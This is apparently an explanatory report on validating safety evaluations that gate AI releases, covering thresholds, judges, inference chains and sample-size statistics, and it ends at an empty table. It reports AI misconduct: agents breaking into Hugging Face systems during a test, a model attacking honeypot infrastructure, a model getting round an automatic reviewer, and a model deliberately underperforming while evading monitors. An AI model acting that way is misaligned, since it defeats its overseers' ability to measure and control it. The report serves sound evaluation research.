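# Validation standards for safety evaluations that decide whether an AI system is released

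## What it means to make a release depend on a safety test

A safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI system's dangerous capabilities, its harmful behaviour or its safeguards. Developers and regulators increasingly use the results to decide whether the public gets the system. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its rules for hacking ability. After further tests, the company concluded that it had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested the protections. On 3 September it released the model but limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. What would justify trusting the results behind that decision?

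Making a release depend on a safety test involves documentation, validation and enforcement. The developer must write down enough about the test for somebody else to check it. Somebody must also show that the evaluation is good enough for one named decision about one system, for the people and conditions that the decision affects. Measurement specialists call this validation for purpose. Enforcement is needed because good evidence changes little unless somebody can refuse or stop a release when the evidence falls short.

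A release gate is a rule that makes a release depend on the result of an evaluation. The threshold is the result at which the decision changes. Whoever runs the gate has to set the threshold before the test, because anyone who sets it afterwards can choose one that gives the decision they want.

The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, an automatic reviewer forbids the model to run a command. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or uses a badly configured setting to get round the reviewer. A judge has to classify each run, and a lenient judge would give the model a better score for the same behaviour.

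A subgroup is a defined set of users, languages, uses or threat actors for which evaluators report results separately. OpenAI set Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so an average refusal rate over all accounts could misstate the rate for both high-risk and ordinary accounts.

### Tests of capability, behaviour and safeguards

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some evaluations measure what a system can do, others look for problematic behaviour, and others test the company's protections. OpenAI used all three kinds on Astra, and a pass means something different in each.

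A capability test is meant to find the most a model can do. Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In a release gate, a high score counts against release, because a model passes by failing at the tasks. A pass is therefore a claim that the model lacks the ability, and that claim is only as strong as the testers' effort to bring the ability out through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. Evaluators call this effort elicitation.

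A behaviour test gives the model an opportunity to misbehave and records what it does. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working through a hacking evaluation. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and built "honeypot" tests, simulated environments in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This result doesn't establish that Astra would refrain outside the tested situations, and that inference is shaky if the model can recognise a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that models increasingly identify some tasks as evaluations and behave differently in them.

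In a safeguard test, testers attack the protections themselves. OpenAI ran a set of jailbreaks, or attempts to trick a model into giving help that it should refuse, and Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. A pass here means that the protections withstood the attacks that the testers tried, at a rate that somebody chose to accept. If each attempt on Astra were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915^10) of succeeding at least once. The true chance may be far lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers (programs that screen conversations for abuse) and later detection of misuse. Still, a refusal rate per request doesn't measure how likely a persistent attacker is to get through, which is presumably what the decision-maker wants to know.

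### From a risk scenario to a decision

A release gate links such tests into a sequence: risk scenario, test, score, threshold, decision, monitoring.

Making a release depend on a safety test begins with a scenario for how harm could come about. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sketches one in which a moderately resourced criminal group uses AI to harvest email addresses, write ransomware and draft convincing messages to small businesses. At each step the AI reduces the skill and time the group needs, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. A tester can use the scenario to identify which abilities matter. For Astra, OpenAI worked from two scenarios. The jailbreak tests address malicious people misusing the model, and the honeypots address the model taking unauthorised actions by itself.

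The test then turns the scenario into tasks, and the judge turns the responses into a score. For some gates, comparing that score with a threshold is simple. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes an automatic gate for applications built on language models. One of its requirements is that the application safely handle malicious instructions and harmful requests in at least 95% of interactions. A computer can apply that threshold without discretion, but choosing it took discretion. The paper calls 95% "near-zero tolerance", although it allows up to one interaction in twenty to fail.

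OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking contains no number. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Because no benchmark score translates directly into "many" or "hardened", OpenAI combined benchmarks with expert-led assessments. In those assessments, Astra escaped from the protected environment of a hardened browser and, in a hardened operating system, went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI judged that these feats met the Critical threshold.

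Developers differ in what they do when a system crosses a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish developers who treat thresholds as tripwires, with outcomes such as "do not release", from those who treat them as ladders on which each rung brings stricter protections. OpenAI uses a ladder. Under its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a system at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Astra's capability result therefore raised the standard that its protections had to meet, and the release then depended on the behaviour and safeguard tests. If those results had been poor, the usual standards for risk management would have called for more protections and another round of assessment, or for no release.

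A gate can also have outcomes other than pass and fail. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) sets out rules for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. Depending on the measure, a failure may only be reported, go to a human reviewer, or block the release. Leaks of personal data and a few other critical failures block the release even if someone has mistakenly configured the measure as report-only. When evidence is missing, the gate can never approve the release and must return "not evaluable" or require manual review. Without such a rule, skipping a test would have the same effect on the release as passing it.

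Monitoring after release can catch problems that the tests missed. OpenAI, for example, runs classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions while customers use it, and these automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised.

Some gates now apply well before release, because a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, as an incident involving Hugging Face showed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on the most advanced models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and external use. According to Ziosi and colleagues, outsiders know much less about decisions to use a model internally than about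 public releases.

### Verification and validation

Verifying an evaluation means checking whether the testers ran it as specified, with the right version of the model, the stated tasks and settings, and the judge named in the protocol. Validating it means checking whether the result supports the release decision.

Even if OpenAI ran ExploitBench exactly as specified, the company still worried about contamination. The model's training data might have included the benchmark's software flaws, in which case a perfect score could reflect memory as much as skill. Verification could not have removed that worry, so OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than Sol. This was validation work because it ruled out one rival explanation of the score, though others remain and need separate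 evidence.

Validating an evaluation also requires knowing which decision it is meant to support, and outsiders cannot always find this out. In engineering, a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme (to pursue hidden aims against their developer's wishes). Its framework allowed external deployment only after an acceptable capability assessment, and the published description of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model cited the safety case. Even so, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. Reviewers in that position can look for flaws in the argument, but they cannot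 judge whether it was good enough because they do not know what it was meant to justify.

Even when it is clear what decision a test will inform, test conditions still differ from real-world use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

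### False passes and false fails

A false pass clears a system that does not meet the safety requirement, and a false fail holds back a system that does.

A model that should fail a safety test can pass by chance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common threshold for hacking ability, under which a model would need stronger safeguards if it ever completed TLO, a simulated network attack, within a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). But a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time, and the scores that the paper compares come from ten attempts. A threshold of "any success at all" therefore means little unless it also specifies the number of attempts.

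The model may be another source of false passes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, disclosed that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI noted that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The weakness matters for any danger where a low score would clear the model, but hardly matters for the hacking threshold, which Astra's scores had already crossed.

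False fails come from tests harsher than real use, judges who mark harmless answers as harmful, or overcautious thresholds. They lose the developer sales and time. In November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. The harm from a false pass falls largely on people who had no say in the release, such as the owners of a hacked network. A developer that runs its own gate therefore bears the full effect of a false fail immediately, but only part of the harm from a false pass, and later. This gives outsiders good reason to want the evidence, though it does not show that any developer has bent a result.

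Caution burdens users as well. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. When software calls the model directly through OpenAI's programming interface, an interrupted task stops entirely. These interruptions are false alarms about single tasks, while a false fail concerns the whole system, but both involve the same trade-off between preventing harm and allowing legitimate use. Interruptions can also reduce security, because the legitimate work includes defensive security, and a defender whose task stops may leave a flaw open for longer.

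Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and the term "safety margin" is used for moves in either direction. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a margin to allow for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. This margin guards against false passes, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* uses the same term for a margin that guards against false fails. On one measure the application normally scored between 92 and 95%, and the threshold was set at 80% so that ordinary fluctuation would not trigger a needless return to the previous version.

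### Who sets and applies the gates

For the most capable general-purpose models, developers mostly do both. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks of this kind in 2025. They also found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

The frameworks differ enough to change outcomes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the TLO attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High, added safeguards and opened an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's framework had no formal threshold for hacking, so the higher score triggered no protocol, and any precautions Anthropic took went beyond what its framework required.

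Developers sometimes hold models back. OpenAI declined to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Each company set the standard it applied. Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for blocking models that cross capability thresholds without matching protections. In the United States these remain proposals.

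Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models and publish guidance. But NPR found no law that requires outside evaluation (the EU's AI Act only recommends it), so an institute's findings generally inform a developer's decision without binding it. Regulators of particular products have more power, because an AI system inside a medical device or an aircraft has to satisfy the rules for that product. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than leaving it to individual companies. Frameworks for frontier AI typically contain no such figure.

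## What it means to validate a test for a particular release decision

A regulator that sets an acceptable failure rate, as the Federal Aviation Administration does, still has to know whether a test result shows that a system meets it. Designers of school exams and psychological tests have long faced the same problem, because schools, clinics and employers use the scores to make decisions about people. The US professional standards for these tests, quoted in *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016), define validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use.

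Under this definition, a test is valid only for a specific interpretation and use of its results. Answers to a set of chemistry questions could be good evidence that a model is a competent tutor but poor evidence that the model couldn't help someone make a nerve agent.

### From the test to the use of its score

Testers used to validate a test mainly by comparing its scores with an outcome they already trusted. For example, an employer can check whether a block puzzle predicts good work by giving it to new recruits and looking at their work a year later. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with cases where no trusted outcome exists. Nobody can directly observe a person's proneness to anxiety, for instance, so testers have no definitive measure to compare with the scores from an anxiety test. Cronbach and Meehl called such a property a construct.

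"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argues that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." It gives the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the scores to predict sweating. But someone who says that the test measures anxiety has to deal with rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Anxiety becomes a better explanation than ambition if the scores also correlate with classmates' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

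Several of Cronbach and Meehl's rules apply to release gates. Whoever promotes a test bears the burden of proof, and nobody should base a final decision on the test until the evidence is in. A tester who changes the scoring after a disappointing result must validate the new version on fresh data. Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching. If coaching makes pupils better at their schoolwork, the rise in their scores is genuine, but if it only makes them better at taking the test, the test is a poor measure of what they can do. A developer that trains a model on prompts resembling a safety test must likewise show whether the training made the model safer or only better at the test.

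Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, extended the idea from the 1970s onwards. One of his examples is a dictated spelling test. A pupil who does badly has failed to spell the words, but before concluding that the pupil *cannot* spell them, the teacher must rule out boredom, inattention and deafness. Similarly, a low score on a capability test shows that an AI model did not complete the task, but the release decision depends on showing that it could not. A broken tool, weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance would each give a capable model a low score. OpenAI's testers found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected.

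Messick described two general ways a test can go wrong. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as a jailbreak test does if it contains only single messages but real attackers hold long conversations. It can also measure something irrelevant. For example, a model that refuses requests because they contain alarming words will score well on a test full of such words.

He also thought that a good measure might still be the wrong one to use, and that validation had to consider the social consequences of using it. Cizek disagrees in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, arguing that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for how people use it, and that confusing them has held back both theory and practice. For a release decision, the dispute is largely about vocabulary, since somebody has to supply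 both kinds of support. But the distinction is useful in practice because measurement specialists can estimate how likely a model is to give dangerous help, but have no special authority to decide how much dangerous help the public should accept.

### Four inferences behind a release gate

People who ran tests found Messick's programme hard to apply. From the early 1990s, the measurement theorist Michael Kane developed a more practical procedure. The tester writes down every inference that leads from the answers to the decision, then looks for evidence for and against each one. Kane names four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. A strong inference cannot make up for a failed one, because each starts from the conclusion of the one before.

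*Scoring* turns a response into a result, which depends on the judge. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a small test of whether models can tell an instruction they should follow from one that merely appears in a quotation or document. In a pilot, an AI judge agreed with Reynolds's labels on 67 to 98% of results, depending on the kind of label, but on none of the outputs that Reynolds marked as risky. Scoring can also lose information. A model may refuse a request because it recognises the danger, because it misunderstood the instruction or because a tool broke, and a pass/fail label records all three as a refusal.

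*Generalisation* is the step from the tasks in the test to all tasks like them. It requires testers to define the wider set of tasks and take a fair and large enough sample of it. For instance, OpenAI's 20 recent browser flaws are a sample of the flaws that Astra might exploit, and 20 is a small number if those flaws vary a lot.

*Extrapolation* is the step from performance on tasks like those in the test to what happens when people use the system, and it is often the weakest step in safety testing. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. That proportion describes how a model responds to selected prompts, but the risk after release also depends on how often users send such prompts and how much harm follows. Yu and colleagues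 combined failure rates with estimates of how common the requests are in real use, and showed that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in risk.

Tests for dangerous capabilities usually extrapolate from a proxy, such as answering questions about laboratory methods, because testers rarely ask a model to do the dangerous task itself. A low score on the proxy is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the ability that the proxy tests. If the model could help an attacker in some other way, a low score is weak evidence that it is safe.

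The *decision* inference, from an estimate of risk in real use to a choice about release, needs its own evidence even when the estimate is sound. A school-readiness test, for example, may correctly predict which children will struggle, but to justify keeping low scorers back for a year, someone must show that they do better after the extra year than they would have done without it. Likewise, a developer that responds to a high hacking score by adding safeguards needs evidence that the safeguards reduce the harm, as well as evidence that the score predicts it.

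### What the proposals for AI ask developers to state

Researchers have begun to adapt this theory to AI. Their proposals differ on what should be documented and what should happen when evidence is missing.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that someone wants to make on the basis of a test. Some claims concern a *criterion*, which testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the algebra questions in a particular textbook. Others concern a *construct*, such as mathematical reasoning. If a model solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, that is reasonable evidence that it can also solve the textbook's questions, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The further a claim goes beyond what the testers measured, the more evidence it requires.

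Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues suggest five questions for finding gaps in an evaluation's validity. Does it cover all the relevant cases? Does it agree with an established standard, or predict later outcomes? Does it measure the intended construct? Do its results hold in other settings? What happens when people act on its results? *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), their brief for policymakers, applies these questions to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions, of which even experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It doesn't establish the same ability in other specialised fields, and it gives little support to a claim of general reasoning.

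An advantage of this approach is that an evaluation too weak for one claim can still support a narrower one. The brief recommends requiring developers to state which capability claims their evaluations support, and why, before anyone deploys an AI system in a critical field such as healthcare. But most of its examples concern claims that a model can do something, and a success is fairly direct evidence for such a claim. Release gates for dangerous capabilities need evidence that a model cannot do something, and failures are much less direct evidence of that.

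In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, examine those claims of inability. They write that when a developer argues from a low score that a model is safe, the developer assumes that it has considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that its proxy tasks are good ones, and that its elicitation was adequate.

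How far a developer can justify these assumptions depends on the danger. If the danger is that people will misuse the model, testers only have to do as well as the attackers could. Testers can gain an advantage by using a version without safety training and training it further on the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. If the model might cause harm by itself, there is no human attacker to match, so testers would need to find something close to the limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think it is unclear how anyone could show that they had.

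"Declare and Justify" lists seven further assumptions that a developer makes when it uses today's tests to predict the danger of its next model, including that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop. Under the paper's proposal, developers would have to publish and justify all such assumptions, have outside experts review the justifications, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate.

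That requirement comes close to an all-or-nothing choice. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, offer a wider range of outcomes. They propose a Validity Case, in which an institution states the claim behind a decision and the evidence that the data support it. The institution must also explain what could undermine the claim, why the evidence applies to the people and setting in question, and how much reliance the evidence justifies. It must name who has to answer challenges and which changes, such as a new model or a new group of patients, require fresh validation.

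The paper is written for institutions that use AI to judge people. Its main example is an employer whose model accurately predicts how long recruits stay in a job. Managers read a low score as a sign of laziness and want to reject low-scoring applicants automatically. The prediction may be sound, but it doesn't measure diligence, and it is based only on people the employer had already hired. The paper also gives an example of a well-supported inference. One system detects a diabetic eye disease from signs visible in photographs of the retina, and researchers have compared its answers with those of eye specialists. That evidence justifies relying on the system to detect the disease, but using it to guide treatment in a particular clinic would require more evidence.

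An assessor of a Validity Case can reach four findings. The right-hand column below extends them to release gates, which Mukundan and colleagues do not discuss.

| Finding | Response in the Validity Case | Equivalent for a release gate |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning or measure | Reformulate or withdraw it | Rewrite the gate before testing |
| The claim makes sense but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or do not rely on the claim | Postpone the release or restrict it |
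| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, with enforceable limits and monitoring | Release to the users and for the purposes tested |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend reliance and reconsider past decisions | Suspend the system and recheck earlier approvals |

The extension is fairly natural, because a release gate also uses data to support a claim and the claim to justify an action. The legal argument is harder to transfer because it rests on an Indian Supreme Court judgment about privacy and on the dignity of the person being judged, whereas a release gate is applied to a product.

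A safety case is an argument that the whole system is safe enough, so it covers more than any of these documents. Its author divides that claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one. For a medical assistant, the narrower claims might be that unsafe answers are rare, that patients can recognise when to call a doctor, and that the company would notice and correct a dangerous pattern. A test result supports the claim about unsafe answers, and the validation gives the reasons why it does.

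A safety case can be bad even if its test is valid, for instance because it overlooks a way the system could cause harm. It can also be good despite a mediocre test if it relies mainly on other protections. Either way, readers need to know which decision the safety case supports. Google DeepMind's outside reviewers did not know this, so they could not assess the decision inference.

### A working definition

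For a release decision, validation for purpose means showing two things with evidence that others can check. The first is that a passing result supports a stated claim about one version of a system, for specified users under specified conditions. The second is that the risk of a wrong decision at the chosen threshold stays within a limit set in advance.

Each part rules out a common shortcut. Naming the version stops a developer from testing one model and releasing another with different instructions or tools. Naming the users and conditions stops the developer from treating a result obtained for doctors as if it applied to patients. Setting the tolerated error requires someone to state how often they would accept a false pass, and how many false fails they would accept in exchange. If any part changes, the old evidence may still count, but somebody has to explain why.

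### How much 300 safe answers prove

Suppose a company wants to release a medical chat assistant. It will do so only if fewer than 1.5% of the assistant's answers on medication are unsafe, meaning they could harm a patient who followed them. This limit applies to one version of the assistant, used by adults who ask in English without a clinician present. The company accepts at most a 5% chance of passing an assistant whose true rate of unsafe answers is 1.5% or more.

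Testers send 300 prompts, and the judge finds no unsafe answers. That doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If the true rate were above 1.0%, fewer than one test in twenty would find no failures. Since 1.0% is below the 1.5% limit, the assistant passes.

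But the calculation assumes that each prompt provides new information. Test writers often save effort by rewording a question. Suppose the 300 prompts are really 30 families of 10, and one family contains ten ways of asking whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. A model that knows the answer will probably get most of the ten right, and a model that doesn't will probably get most of them wrong. Statisticians measure this similarity with a within-family correlation, which runs from 0 (the prompts in a family are as good as independent) to 1 (they all succeed or fail together). With m prompts in each family and a correlation of r, the effective sample is:

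effective sample = number of prompts / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 prompts carry about as much information as 81 independent ones. The upper bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/81), or about 3.6%, and the assistant no longer passes.

| How the 300 prompts relate | Effective sample | 95% upper bound after no failures | Passes at 1.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
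| All independent | 300 | 1.0% | Yes |
| 30 families of 10, correlation 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | No |
| 30 families of 10, correlation 0.3 | 81 | 3.6% | No |
| 30 families of 10, correlation 1 | 30 | 9.5% | No |

Even a weak correlation changes the decision. With 30 families and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample can never exceed 100, however many variants of the same questions the testers add, so the bound can never fall below about 3%. To pass, the company needs more families. If every answer were safe, 74 families of 10 would be enough.

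The correlation is hard to know because a test with no failures contains no information about whether failures cluster. The company has to estimate it from earlier versions that did fail or assume a cautious value. Reynolds's pilot, which produced 54 results from 18 test items, shows how much clustering can matter. Once Reynolds grouped the results by item, the uncertainty was so large that, for four of six kinds of label, the AI judge's agreement beyond chance could not be distinguished from that of a judge that always gives the same label.

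The test also has to be large enough that a good assistant will usually pass. Suppose the true rate of unsafe answers is 0.5%, a third of the threshold. Even with independent prompts, the assistant would give at least one unsafe answer in a 300-prompt test about 78% of the time. One unsafe answer raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, so the gate would usually reject an assistant that easily meets the requirement. With 1,000 independent prompts, the company could allow up to eight unsafe answers and still keep the bound below 1.5%. The same assistant would then pass about 93% of the time. A small test with a strict rule protects patients from a false pass, but it also rejects many assistants that should pass, and a company under commercial pressure may be tempted to loosen the rule rather than enlarge the test.

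### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the judge is always right. Two numbers describe its errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe answers that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged answers are a mixture of real problems and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

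Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the company runs a larger test and the judge, which has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, flags 2% of the answers. The true rate of unsafe answers is then (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.79, or about 1.3%. In a test of 10,000 answers, roughly 127 would be unsafe, and the judge would catch 101 of them and miss 26. It would also flag 99 of the 9,873 safe answers, so about half of its 200 flags would be false alarms.

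Under its own rule, the company should not release the assistant on this evidence. The correction lowers the estimated rate from 2%, which is above the threshold, to 1.3%, which is below it. But the company promised to limit its chance of a false pass, so a best estimate below the threshold is not enough. Even if the 10,000 answers were independent and the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 1.6%, which is still above the threshold.

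The company won't know the judge's error rates exactly. If the specificity were 99.5% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would be 1.9%. If it were 98.5%, the corrected rate would be 0.6%. When unsafe answers are rare, a small error in the specificity changes the corrected rate a lot, because the judge has so many safe answers to misclassify. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 safe answers that experts have checked. The company also has to show that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the new assistant's answers as on the ones experts checked, because a new version may fail in ways the judge hasn't been tested on.

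### From the prompts in the test to the questions patients ask

The upper bounds above concern a wider set of questions than the 300 in the test. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formally define this difference in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, while *generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on all questions like them.

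Evaluators often report one score without saying whether it applies only to the prompts tested or to that kind of question in general. The score may be almost the same for both, but the uncertainty differs. If only the 300 medication prompts matter, the choice of prompts adds no sampling error because the test contains all of them, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the assistant would answer them safely on another try. A release decision depends on how the assistant handles medication questions in general, so evaluators must also account for the uncertainty that comes from having picked those 300.

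According to NIST's announcement *New Report*, a common shortcut for calculating the margin of error makes it too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalised accuracy. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 advanced language models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy, but their difference in generalised accuracy could have been due to chance. If a company calls its new assistant safer than the old one because of such a difference, it has shown this only for the questions in its test.

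Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is and how able each AI system is. These methods need more assumptions than a simple average, some of which evaluators can check, but they can give a more precise estimate. They also separate variation between questions from variation across repeated attempts at the same question. On two tasks in one benchmark, a set of AI systems averaged about 83%. On word problems about a table of penguins, the systems were fairly consistent when given the same question repeatedly, but some questions were much harder than others. On logical fallacies, they were less consistent on the same question.

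For the medical assistant, the distinction could change what the company does next. A 2% rate of unsafe answers might come from a few drugs that the assistant always gets wrong, and the company could correct those answers or block questions about those drugs. It might also come from occasional errors on every drug, in which case singling out particular drugs would not help.

Generalised accuracy applies only to questions like those in the test. If every test prompt includes all the relevant details, the result covers only complete questions, but patients may not mention the other medicines they take. A claim about Spanish speakers would need a separate sample of Spanish prompts. Statistical methods cannot fill these gaps, because nobody collected the necessary data.

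Research on medical chatbots suggests the gaps are large. Mukundan and colleagues describe a study in which doctors assessed 888 answers from four public chatbots to 222 questions from patients. Between 5 and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot, although the study did not estimate how often such answers occur in everyday use. In another study, 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those helped by a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those using their usual sources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some participants gave the models incomplete information, the models misinterpreted some of what they were given, and participants did not always follow good advice.

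The company could test the assistant with actual patients or narrow the claim, for example by having a clinician check each answer before the patient sees it. It would also need to reconsider the threshold. At a rate of 1.5%, a million answers about medication would include 15,000 unsafe ones, and the rate does not distinguish those that would cause a stomach ache from those that would cause a fatal bleed. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

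### Can anyone require something that never ends?

The best argument against making validation compulsory comes from validation theorists. Cronbach and Meehl write that no developer can run every possible test of an interpretation. Messick saw validation as scientific inquiry, which no checklist could complete. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that people have been trying to improve intelligence tests for more than a century. If the work never ends, a rule that only validated evaluations may decide a release seems either to block every release or to leave officials accepting whatever evidence the developer has when it wants to launch.

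Validation can continue indefinitely, but a release decision has to be made at some point, and the evidence for it can match the stakes. Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to state the degree of validity as definitely as they could, rather than declare a test valid once and for all. Kane's procedure makes the task finite, because a regulator can list the inferences behind one decision and ask for evidence on each. Mukundan and colleagues would make the review stricter as the possible harm grows and as the claim becomes harder to support. Under their framework, incomplete evidence leads to a narrower use.

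When a test measures a rate, it is easy to require more evidence for more serious harms. If every answer is safe and the prompts are independent, it takes 59 prompts to show with 95% confidence that the rate of unsafe answers is below 5%, 199 to show that it is below 1.5%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. A regulator could accept the smallest test for rude answers and require the largest for answers that might kill someone. A company that serves millions of people can easily run this many prompts, although having doctors check the answers would make the larger tests expensive.

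The reply is less convincing for the most dangerous capabilities, which call for the strongest evidence but are the hardest to get good evidence about. No number of prompts can show that testers have reached the limit of what a model could do by itself. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue that developers should still run the tests but should not use them to argue that a system is safe, and that development should stop if the assumptions remain unjustified. A critic could fairly say that this evidence rule amounts to a ban on some systems. But waiving the rule would move the risk from the developer to the public without improving the evidence. A government that wants to move the risk can say so openly instead of accepting a weak test as proof.

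Scaling the demands to the stakes also gives power to whoever decides how high the stakes are. A developer that classes its medical assistant as a source of general information would face lighter demands than one that classes its assistant as a source of medical advice, even if patients used both assistants the same way. A regulator can reduce this problem by basing the classification on how people use the system.

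Some evaluators limit their claims though no rule requires it. Reynolds writes that the evidence behind the new benchmark supports using it to diagnose faulty test items, judges and models, but that certifying a system for deployment would need separate evidence. Mukundan and colleagues concede that a completed template gives no assurance by itself, and that the Validity Case still needs a trial to see whether different assessors reach consistent findings and whether decisions improve. It is unknown whether a formal requirement would make evaluators more likely to state such limits.

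## What other fields require before a test may be relied on

Employers, banks, laboratories and drug companies act on test results, and wrong results can hurt people. Regulators and professional bodies have therefore written rules for showing that a test or model is good enough for its job. This section compares four sets of rules, of which three are American and one is an international standard.

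| | Employment tests (Uniform Guidelines) | Bank models (SR 11-7) | Testing laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025) | AI in drug applications (FDA draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
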